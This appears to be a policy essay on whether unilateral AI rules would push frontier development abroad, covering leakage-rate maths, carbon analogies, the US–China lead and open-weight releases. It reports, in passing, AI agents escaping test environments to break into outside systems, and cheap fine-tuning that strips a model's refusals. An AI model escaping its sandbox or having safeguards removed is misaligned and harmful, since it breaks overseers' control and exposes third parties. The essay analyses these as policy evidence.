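OpenAI was lobbying for a broad exception to copyright, so it had good reason to emphasise the law. Even so, a statement about where companies put new training runs is more believable than a threat to move existing operations. OpenAI also called large infrastructure projects long-term commitments of capital and people, and mentioned Stargate, its $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure in the United States. If that is right, unattractive laws would make it hard for Britain to get big data centres, but the United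 States could probably tighten its laws without quickly losing the ones it has.

OpenAI also predicted that developers would probably "deprioritize the market" if Britain demanded more sensitive disclosures than other countries. That prediction is about product releases. OpenAI also expected researchers to gather wherever companies develop and train models, and therefore expected Britain to lose talent under a restrictive copyright law.

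The evidence on researchers is less gloomy, because a good deal of research has so far stayed in Britain without the training runs. The UK government knows of no frontier training in British data centres, yet people in Britain do help develop frontier models. They can work on things like system design without a local data centre. The government estimates that this development work contributed about £2 billion to the economy in 2024.

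It is much harder to tell how far copyright law explains the missing training runs. British companies developed around 11% of the world's "notable" AI models in 2010–14, around 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The government thinks copyright is probably a barrier for companies that want to train frontier models, but it also mentions compute availability and energy costs. The law on commercial training did not get much stricter over this period, so something else must have changed too, even if it was only the amount of data and compute that a notable model needs.

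The government also cites a survey in which about one in three British AI start-ups were considering relocation. Over 25% cited better funding and access to a larger market, and over 10% cited the regulatory environment. These figures suggest that regulation matters less than funding and market access. But start-ups that consider moving often stay, and most start-ups do not train frontier models.

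The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that developers often train models where copyright law is most flexible, but says it remains uncertain whether reform would bring significant AI investment to Britain. To work out how much training the current law has displaced, officials would need to know how much companies would have done in Britain under a looser one, which might be very little given the country's energy costs.

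### The leakage rate

Researchers who study climate policy have a similar problem. If one country makes companies pay for their carbon emissions, some of the emissions it prevents may reappear in other countries. The usual measure of this is the leakage rate:

L = A / H

H is the activity the rule stops at home, and A is the extra activity it causes elsewhere through relocation or substitution. Both are differences from what would have happened without the rule, so a foreign developer's growth counts towards A only to the extent that the rule caused it.

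Someone who objects that a rule "would only shift development" is claiming that A is at least as large as H, and so that L is at least 1. That is a strong claim, because even if L were 0.9 and most of the activity reappeared abroad, the world would still have less of it than before.

Total activity can fall without reducing total risk, because foreign developers might be more reckless. If each unit of activity abroad is k times as risky as a unit at home, the rule removes H units of home risk and adds k × A. Total risk falls only if k × A is smaller than H, which means L must be below 1/k.

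For example, a rule might stop 100 units of activity at home and cause 40 units abroad, a leakage rate of 40%. If each unit abroad is twice as risky (k = 2), risk falls by 100 at home and rises by 80 abroad, for a net fall of 20. The rule would break even at a leakage rate of 50%, and at 60% total risk would rise by 20.

People who agree about L can therefore disagree about the rule. Someone who thinks foreign developers are five times as dangerous should oppose it unless leakage is below 20%. Someone who expects foreign models to be weaker might set k at one half, and total risk would then fall even if somewhat more activity appeared abroad than the rule stopped at home. A government that cares only about its own residents can define k by the harm that reaches them, so k would be close to zero for risks that stay abroad.

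The formula's result also depends on how activity is counted. If one large training run moves abroad and a hundred small ones stop, leakage is 1% by number of runs but could be over 90% by compute. Compute is probably the better measure for catastrophic risk, though a poor one if algorithms improve quickly.

Adding up units of risk also makes less sense for superintelligence, ControlAI's main worry. If a single system built anywhere could cause human extinction, halving the number of projects might only postpone it. In that case, the leakage rate matters mostly because it affects the length of the delay.

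### What happened under carbon pricing

There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of L for AI regulation, but there are many for carbon. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. In the 25 modelling studies with comparable estimates, leakage averaged 27% and ranged from about −8% to 90%. Leakage can be negative if, for instance, companies abroad adopt cleaner technology that the scheme encouraged.

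Two OECD working papers study carbon leakage using historical data. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, and estimates how imports and the emissions embodied in them changed when a country tightened its climate policies. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* uses the carbon prices that individual cement and steel plants faced across 140 countries. Both measure leakage only through trade.

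The last column of this table uses the formula above to give the value of k at which a bounded-operation rule would stop reducing total risk if AI development leaked at the same rate as carbon.

| Estimate | Leakage rate | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling studies, highest | 90% | 1.1 |
| Modelled leakage from California's carbon market | 45% | 2.2 |
| Modelling studies, mean | 27% | 3.7 |
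| Manufacturing in 49 countries, average | 14% | 7.1 |
| Cement and steel, rough calculation | 13% | 7.7 |
| Manufacturing in 49 countries, median | 3% | 33 |

All of these are below 100%, so none supports the claim that a rule only shifts activity. Chen and colleagues mention one American study that estimated leakage at 42% but included a warning that the total might exceed 100% after counting extra coal exports and gas production.

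The size of the regulated economy also affects leakage. In the modelling studies, Chen and colleagues found that leakage fell by nearly 5 percentage points for every additional 10 points of world emissions a scheme covered. The OECD paper on manufacturing likewise found higher leakage from small open economies. If AI is similar, a rule in the United States, where much of the industry is, would leak less than the same rule in Britain.

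What companies moved is perhaps more informative than the averages. Chen and colleagues pooled studies of observed behaviour and found a significant effect on investment, but not on international trade in goods or on transfers of emissions within companies. The investment result is based on 25 estimates from four studies, mainly of the European and Chinese schemes. Some of those studies found a larger effect in industries that are less capital-intensive or otherwise easy to move. Companies apparently kept running their existing plants while making more of their new investments elsewhere, which fits OpenAI's account of how developers choose sites for training.

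A company's finances can also affect whether it moves. *Real effects of climate policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2022) studied California's carbon market, which started in 2013, by comparing changes at Californian plants with changes at plants in other states. Their brief of the same name gives figures for 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed companies. Companies that had trouble raising money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to plants elsewhere. But emissions at their plants in other states rose by 29% compared with plants whose owners had no presence in California. Companies with easier access to money showed no such shift. The two percentages have different baselines, so dividing one by the other would not give a leakage rate.

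Bartram and colleagues found that the constrained companies shifted production to similar plants they owned but were not fully using. An AI developer with access to spare data-centre capacity in another state could do much the same, and faster. A developer without spare capacity would have to compete for chips or build new capacity.

Carbon is an imperfect guide to AI. AI could leak more, because a company can serve a model to foreign customers over the internet at almost no extra cost, whereas cement is heavy and expensive to ship. But AI could also leak less, because few places could host a frontier training run, while someone can open a cement works in almost any country. Many European companies also received free carbon permits, which reduced their reason to leave. Finally, a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so climate researchers can treat k as 1,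 but nobody knows what k is for AI.

The biggest difference between the two policies is that a company can carry on under a carbon price if it pays, whereas a bounded-operation rule that no leading general-purpose model could satisfy would be a ban. Chen and colleagues found that higher carbon prices did not lead to more leakage, and that Chinese pilot schemes caused investment to leak even though their average price was only about $5 a tonne. It would be rash to extend that pattern to a rule that leaves companies no legal way to continue.

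### Battery recycling and self-driving cars

Some scholars think the fear that regulation drives industries away is overblown. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that investment flows towards regulated AI markets, and cites a review that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The review is decent evidence that such effects are often small, but it does not show that regulation attracts investment, since rich countries tend to have more of both for other reasons.

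There are also clear exceptions. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen's *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* examines what happened after the United States made its air-quality standard for lead ten times stricter in 2009, while Mexico's stayed the same. Most of the affected American plants recycled car batteries and other lead-acid batteries. Lead in the air near affected plants fell by about 44% relative to places that already met the standard. But exports of used batteries to Mexico quadrupled by the end of 2014. The value added by Mexican recyclers grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, while it fell by about 2% in comparable industries.

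The researchers then compared births within two miles of the Mexican plants with births two to four miles away. The share of babies with low birthweight rose by about 2 percentage points near the plants, from 9.5% before the change. The American rule therefore protected some people partly by harming others. The paper doesn't estimate L or k, so it doesn't show whether total harm went up, but k was plausibly above 1 because Mexican plants were held to a much looser standard.

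This happened even though the cost of meeting the new standard was not ruinous. Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate of $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants together, or about $700,000 each. They present batteries as a counterexample to research that has found little movement of dirty industry from rich to poor countries, so the case is better evidence that industry can move than that it usually does. Mexico was also a convenient destination, because it already had recycling plants and a bilateral agreement allowed the trade. A developer looking for somewhere to train a frontier model might not find anywhere as convenient. If it did, the country it left might not get a benefit equivalent to cleaner air, because risks from AI can still reach that country over the internet.

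Uber made the quickest move. In December 2016 it launched a self-driving car service in San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that it did not need one because the cars could not continuously drive themselves. *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* (Somerville and Sage, 2016) reports that California revoked the registration of 16 cars. The next day Uber trucked its cars to Arizona, which required no special permit. Uber told CNNMoney that it would expand its pilot there within weeks and thanked Arizona's governor for his support (*Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock*, 2016).

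If all 16 cars went back into use in Arizona, and Uber would not have sent other cars there anyway, the leakage rate L was 100%. But Ratchet+Wrench's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Fleet to Arizona* (2016) reports that 20 other companies testing in California needed the same permit, and Uber's quarrel gave them no new reason to leave. L covers only the activity that a rule stops, so it can be 100% even when nearly the whole industry stays. A headline about one company's departure is therefore poor evidence that many companies are leaving.

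Uber could load its equipment onto trucks overnight, so the closest parallel in AI is a product launch or a run on rented chips. Moving a data centre or a few hundred researchers is harder. Once Uber's tests moved to Phoenix, they also no longer endangered pedestrians in San Francisco. And California required a permit that companies could get. If no developer could demonstrate bounds for a leading general-purpose model, a bounded-operation rule would stop all of them at once, and even a 40% leakage rate would represent a very large amount of development.

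## Whether foreign developers would fill the gap

American developers would find it much harder to escape a bounded-operation rule by moving if it covered the whole United States rather than only California. The bigger worry is that foreign developers might overtake them and build the same dangerous systems a little later. Few countries could host frontier training, so nearly everyone who raises this worry has China in mind.

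How soon China would take the lead depends on how far ahead American developers are now and how fast Chinese developers would advance without an American leader to learn from.

### How far ahead American models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and proprietary models on 3 December using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The Progress Index keeps a common scale over time, unlike the company's better-known Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions. For each major open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the current leader, Claude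 Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The answer depends partly on when the gap is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. It will shrink again when someone releases a better open model.

Raschka compared open models with proprietary ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States only because the leading open model is Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If a Chinese company sells access to a proprietary model that beats Kimi, the national gap is smaller than 93 days. Developers in both countries may also have stronger unreleased models.

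Most other estimates are somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months on its capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, so public scores probably understate the lag. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026).

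A lead of three to nine months is a fair summary, and nobody in this debate thinks it is several years.

### Independent rivals and followers

The first assumption is that rivals advance at their own pace whatever the Americans do. A pause of *m* months then shortens the American lead by *m* months. If the lead is three months, a six-month pause would leave the Americans three months behind, and working at half speed for six months would eliminate the lead. Sacks's warning that the country could lose its lead through overregulation makes most sense on this assumption.

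Rivals may instead depend on the leaders' papers, models and proven methods, in which case slowing the leaders would slow them too. An analysis summarised in ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) compares the United States and China to a speedboat pulling a water-skier. The comparison is a bit too reassuring, because a developer that has caught up keeps what it learned and can build on it.

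Real rivals presumably do some of both. A simple equation can combine the two assumptions:

change in lead per month = g − h − cG

G is the American lead, measured in months of progress at today's American speed. The American speed, g, is 1 today and 0 during a pause. The rival's own speed, h, is how fast it would advance with nobody to learn from. The last term is what the rival gains by learning from the leader, which is larger when the rival has more left to learn.

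If the lead has settled at three months, c must equal (1 − h)/3. A fully independent rival has an h of 1, and a pure follower has an h of 0. The values of h in this table are invented, but the rest follows from the equation.

| Rival's home-grown speed | When the rival catches up if Americans stop | Position after a 12-month stop | American lead at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 months | Rival 9 months ahead | Gone after 6 months |
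| 40% | 4.6 months | Rival 3 months ahead | Settles at 0.5 months |
| 20% | 6 months | Rival 1.2 months ahead | Settles at 1.1 months |
| 0% | Never | Almost level | Settles at 1.5 months |

If American developers stopped for a year, they would lose their lead unless the rival can advance only by copying them. They could slow down and keep the lead as long as they still advanced faster than the rival could on its own. Most people who argue that the United States has room to slow down have a slower pace in mind, but a strict bounded-operation rule could mean a complete stop.

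The rule could still slow AI development worldwide even if American developers lost their lead. *A Narrow Path* proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years. A rival with a home-grown speed of 10% would catch up with stopped American developers in about eight months, but over the rest of the 20 years it would make only about two years' worth of progress at today's pace. In practice h would not stay fixed that long, because the rival could build more data centres and hire people laid off by American companies. Still, if followers slow down when the leader does, the leakage rate could be negative, because foreign developers would make less progress than they would without the rule.

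### How much Chinese developers copy

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that people should ask what the gap would look like if the Americans slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a home-grown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, training environments bought from American suppliers and help from American models. They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and might be relatively easy to fix.

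American officials say they have evidence of copying. According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while evading detection.

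Fedasiuk nevertheless thinks that many people in Washington overrate distillation. It helps Chinese developers get a model started on reasoning, but they also do serious research of their own. DeepSeek's January 2025 R1 model owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Moonshot developed its work on swarms of cooperating AI agents at home. Fedasiuk concludes that ending distillation attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, which implies that h is well above zero.

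R1 also shows how hard it is to separate home-grown progress from borrowed progress. About four months earlier, OpenAI had released a preview of its o1 model, which showed that training a model to reason at length was worth the money. DeepSeek still had to work out how to do it, but it knew that the approach could work. If American developers stopped, their Chinese rivals would lose this kind of evidence as well as the American model outputs they train on.

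The past gap between open and closed models doesn't show whether open-model developers depend on the leaders' progress or advance independently. Raschka found that several leading open-weight models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch. Followers would show a fairly steady lag like this, but so would independent rivals that happened to advance at the same speed. Mozilla's figures are harder to explain if open-model developers are only following, because the length of task that open models can complete has doubled every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then pull ahead, whereas a pure follower could narrow the gap but not overtake. Two fitted trends are weak evidence, though, and a real test would require the leading American developers to slow down together, which they have not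 done.

### Nine times the compute

Chinese developers also have far less compute, partly because of American export controls on chips. Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. The spending gap is also large. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

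Parrack argues that the American advantage in compute is worth more than a few months of lead. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research only 1.9 times as fast because researchers can't run every experiment in parallel. The American developer could therefore match the pace of Chinese research with a fraction of its chips and spend the rest on safety and security. Parrack adds that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models or steal their weights, and that a slower pace would give developers time to improve their security.

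This is a good argument for going slower, but not for a strict bounded-operation rule. Parrack assumes that companies would limit research and keep deploying AI, so the United States could run perhaps nine times as many AI workers as China. If nobody could lawfully deploy a leading general-purpose model, most of the US chips would have to run narrower systems or older models, if the law allowed even those. The compute would be useful mainly as a reserve in case Congress repealed the rule. Meanwhile, China could build up its own supply.

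In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project objects to relying on any national lead. He thinks that making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would last. He still wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. He would resume development only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

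### Sunstein on domestic benefits

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, argues in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026) that the United States can often regulate AI without waiting for China. He points out that nobody would suspend the Clean Air Act until China passed a similar law, because American power plants harm Americans and the act reduces that harm. Nor would anyone exempt AI companies from fraud or libel law until China held its own companies to such laws. He thinks an AI commission that built on such laws could protect property and cybersecurity at home whatever China did.

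Climate change is harder, since the benefits of cutting emissions are spread across the world. Sunstein argues that acting alone is still worthwhile, because each cut reduces damage to Americans and may encourage other countries to act. He supports an AI commission provided it addresses serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation at home or endangering American interests. He warns, for instance, that a rule meant to prevent AI cyberattacks could backfire if it also held back AI that defends against them.

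Whether this reasoning extends to risks that cross borders depends on how those risks add up. Sunstein's climate argument works well for accidents, which add up much as emissions do because every additional system a company runs carries its own chance of one. In the summer of 2026, as Parrack recounts, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models. Others got into a Medicare statistics portal and an Australian state's parks app. An American rule could have prevented those break-ins regardless of what anyone did in China.

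It works less well for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help making a pathogen needs only one sufficiently capable model, so the danger depends mostly on the most helpful model an attacker can get, whereas the harm from emissions depends on the total. If the rule keeps a dangerous American model off the market and anyone can download an equally capable Chinese one three months later, Americans are safer for about three months. The rule would buy more time if Chinese developers slowed down without an American leader, so the domestic benefit Sunstein asks about depends on h.

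Matt Reardon raised a related objection in the comments on Sunstein's post. Many people in the AI debate expect the winner to take everything once capabilities pass some threshold, with a small chance that the race ends in disaster for everyone. Reardon accepted that some AI rules are worthwhile whatever competitors do, but thought the current argument was about rules strong enough to prevent existential catastrophe. A bounded-operation rule aimed at superintelligence is that kind of rule, and Sunstein's second condition would also be hard to meet if the rule stopped most general-purpose work.

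### The case for staying ahead

President Trump rejects slowing down. According to ChinaTechNews, he wrote in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead, or will it save us from doomsday?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that he has also called fears of catastrophe a "hoax". Senator Ted Cruz told an audience that he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones. If he meant this literally, Cruz was conceding that the technology is dangerous and treating the danger as a reason to get it first.

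The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) makes a more careful case about treaties, arguing that American companies would more or less obey any restrictions while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is behind in foundation models and hardware, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. This asymmetry would be even greater under a unilateral rule, which would not apply to China at all. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, host Sebastian Mallaby concluded more generally that a country should want slow and safe development either everywhere or nowhere, because going slowly alone increases the threat from those who don't.

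Even some people who want a slowdown accept part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the improvement of their models. But he wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. His company would lose its main business under a strict ban, though it would also lose money under the slowdown he proposes.

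Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up oversight to stay ahead. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for a lead that disappears within months. Abiri also does not think the lead brings security while it lasts, because weaker oversight raises the risk of disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, biological weapons in the medium term and uncontrollable systems in the long term, and every country that races adds to the danger for all of them.

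The argument that leads are short-lived is persuasive against deregulation, but it supports a ban much less strongly. If leads disappear within months, a country gains little by racing, but it also falls behind within months if it stops. A country that keeps developing AI under sensible rules might stay roughly level with its rivals. Abiri defends well-designed regulation and says companies report that it streamlines their work, but a near-total ban is hard to defend on those grounds.

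The Brookings Institution's *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) also argues that the race comparison oversimplifies the two countries' goals and strategies. In *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, a Brookings podcast from September 2026, Thomas Wright, Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan discussed whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats. If China mainly wants to use AI in its factories and public services, overtaking the Americans at the frontier matters less to it than American politicians assume. But a Chinese developer could still build a dangerous model even if its government isn't trying to win a race.

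### The rules that Chinese developers already face

China already regulates AI. Beijing introduced a major set of rules in 2021, according to ChinaTechNews. They cover recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose what appears in a news feed, and require certain providers to file details of their algorithms with the government. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* describes China's framework for AI risks as extensive.

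Chatbots come under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that is not. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, explains what the assessment should involve. Assessors put at least 1,000 sample questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of prohibited content, such as discrimination or incitement to overthrow the state. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse.

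Like a bounded-operation rule, these requirements make the provider produce evidence before it launches a service. But the evidence they require is about what a model usually says, whereas a bounded-operation rule would require evidence of limits on what it can do. A model capable of helping with a pathogen could pass if it declined enough of the sampled questions, even if a determined user could later get round its refusals. The research exemption also lets a company train a model of any capability without showing that it has limits. So an American company's Chinese rivals face plenty of paperwork and censorship, but none of these rules would stop them from building the models that a bounded-operation rule would forbid.

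*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Singer doubts that this position is permanent and thinks Beijing may reconsider as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Stricter Chinese rules would lower h even without an agreement between the two governments.

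## Open-weight releases as a way around the rule

A Chinese developer can get its model into American companies by publishing the weights, without needing American staff, servers or customers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that most Chinese AI developers publish their weights. If they continue, a bounded-operation rule could remove American general-purpose models and leave American users with Chinese ones.

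### How a release abroad gets past a regulator at home

Suppose the United States adopted the rule and a developer in Beijing trained a model that could not satisfy it. The developer uploads the weights to a site that hosts models. People in dozens of countries download them, and some upload copies to other sites. An American company puts its copy on servers it owns or rents, where it runs without any connection to Beijing. The company's engineers then fine-tune the model, training it a little further on their own data, and perhaps build it into a product with a different name.

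If the developer had sold access instead of releasing the weights, the regulator could have ordered it to change the model or block American users. Such an order cannot affect copies that are already public. The regulator has authority over an American company that uses the model, but it has to find out about that use first, and someone who downloaded the weights to commit a crime won't report it.

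The largest models are still hard to run. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 35 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Few people have that much hardware at home, but a medium-sized company could rent it, and smaller models run on a single machine.

### Why a bound on the original may not hold for a copy

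A safety case for a hosted model can rely on controls such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring what users ask. Once the weights leave the developer's servers, the developer can no longer monitor use, and refusals are cheap to remove. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises a congressional report, reports that testers took the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu and, for an estimated $4,400, cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

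Fine-tuning a model takes far less data than training one from scratch, as an analysis of SB 1047 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows. The analysis cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's own guidance was that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples. The committee put that at about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the estimated training data.

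An inability argument holds up better, since removing refusals does not teach a model chemistry it never learned. But the developer would have to fine-tune the model as hard as an attacker would and allow for tools that do not exist yet. It would also have to renew the safety case periodically, as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. If the new case fails, a company can withdraw a hosted model but not weights it has already published.

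*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 for four kinds of evaluation suited to the risks of open weights. One family had all four, and most had none.

### The argument about weights from another state

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democrats who represented Silicon Valley in Congress, made the open-weight objection to SB 1047 in a letter to the Speaker of the California Assembly on 19 August. They argued that California could not stop people from publishing modified models in another state, and that Californians could then download them. They concluded that the bill would have "minimal effect" on anyone trying to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make one.

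This argument was weak as applied to other American states. The bill's definition of a developer mentioned no place, so Meta could not have escaped it by publishing from Nevada. The bill was meant to make Meta take care before the original release, not to stop people who cheaply modified the model afterward. They would have had no duties under it, even in California.

The argument is much stronger when the rule can't be enforced against the original developer. In 2024, the open-weight developer people worried about losing was Meta. Now the best open-weight model is Chinese, so Lofgren and Eshoo's objection is stronger than it was then.

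Their letter also predicted that the bill would push developers towards keeping their models closed. Lofgren had gone further in her letter of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee, writing that the "natural response" would be to stop releasing open-source models. Closing models is the opposite of publishing weights to escape a rule. Regulated developers could close their models while unregulated ones kept publishing, but the leakage would then come from substitution.

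Mozilla, the open-model research group EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) raised a different objection. They told Wiener on 8 August that developers would find it "difficult if not impossible" to certify how modified versions of their models would behave. They compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would use it to write a ransom note.

The comparison is unfair to the bill, because a kidnapper could use a pen instead. SB 1047 applied only to harms that a model caused or helped to cause, and it excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The letter's objection to the testing requirement was stronger. The draft at the time required developers to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about modified copies as well as the original, and nobody knew how to do that for every modification.

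### How SB 1047 treated copies

Early drafts of California's SB 1047 required developers to be able to switch off their models, with a hard-to-follow exception for some licensed copies, and open-source developers feared they would have to build in a kill switch. The June amendments limited the duty to training runs and to models and copies that the developer controlled. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener told Lofgren that the duty ended for any model the developer no longer possessed, including one it had open-sourced. The change answered the kill-switch objection, but it also meant the shutdown duty offered no protection once a dangerous model's weights were public.

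The June amendments also closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model to another set of machines and treat the copy as a "derivative", exempt from most of the bill.

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune somebody else's model would have no obligations, and that no agency could lower that figure. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that the fine-tuning also had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations before the result counted as a new model with a new responsible developer. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the two figures in the bill's main threshold, that much fine-tuning would cost $30 million, so a company that spent $20 million would still have no obligations.

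*Guide to SB 1047* says the original developer remained responsible below those thresholds. The final text, as archived by AGORA, is less clear, because it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy whose safeguards someone removed for $4,400, which is the most worrying kind. A court might still have held the original developer responsible, because the bill also required it to assess the risks of later modification and to take reasonable care that its own model did not materially enable a disaster.

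Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* suggested that, under an earlier draft of SB 1047, Meta might be able to comply only by not publishing its weights. Some of the bill's supporters thought it should work that way. Even after the August changes, Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models". That seems about right for models capable of serious harm, since a developer that knows how cheaply users can remove its safeguards would struggle to argue that the release was careful.

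### American companies already use Chinese weights

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They argue for restricting those models, as is clear from the title of the press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). But they obtained documents and briefings from three companies, so the report has details that are hard to find elsewhere.

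Bot Mutiny summarises what they learned:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.
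- DoorDash has made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, by which it means at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs.

Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, a large share for models that Congress regards as a threat. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because a single copy can serve millions of customers or go unused.

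Price seems to be the main attraction. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted the company's chief executive, Brian Chesky, as calling Qwen "fast and cheap". The November report also mentions customisation and performance close to the frontier.

The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. This suggests the comparison is overstated.

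Businesses can also get open weights from several countries. Besides Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, they can download Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December, and Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in late October, according to The Next Web. A bounded-operation rule in the United States might have stopped Amazon, but it would not have stopped Moonshot or Mistral. American companies chose Chinese weights while they could still buy access to better American models. If a rule took those American models off the market, many more companies would presumably switch.

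### Would a regulated developer publish its weights to escape?

Publishing a model's weights is an expensive way for a leading developer to avoid a rule. A company that sells access to a model earns money whenever customers use it. If it publishes the weights, any cloud company can offer the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had not paid any Chinese developer for the models they used.

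A developer that releases open weights still has to fund its next model. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help them bear those losses. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* identifies several commercial strategies for open weights but describes their long-term viability as uncertain. Some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. Amazon has another reason to give a model away, because it also rents out the computers that people run models on. A company that mainly sells access to its own models doesn't have that other source of income.

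In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) want the US government to create incentives for companies to license their models permissively. This suggests that publishing models is not already in the companies' interest.

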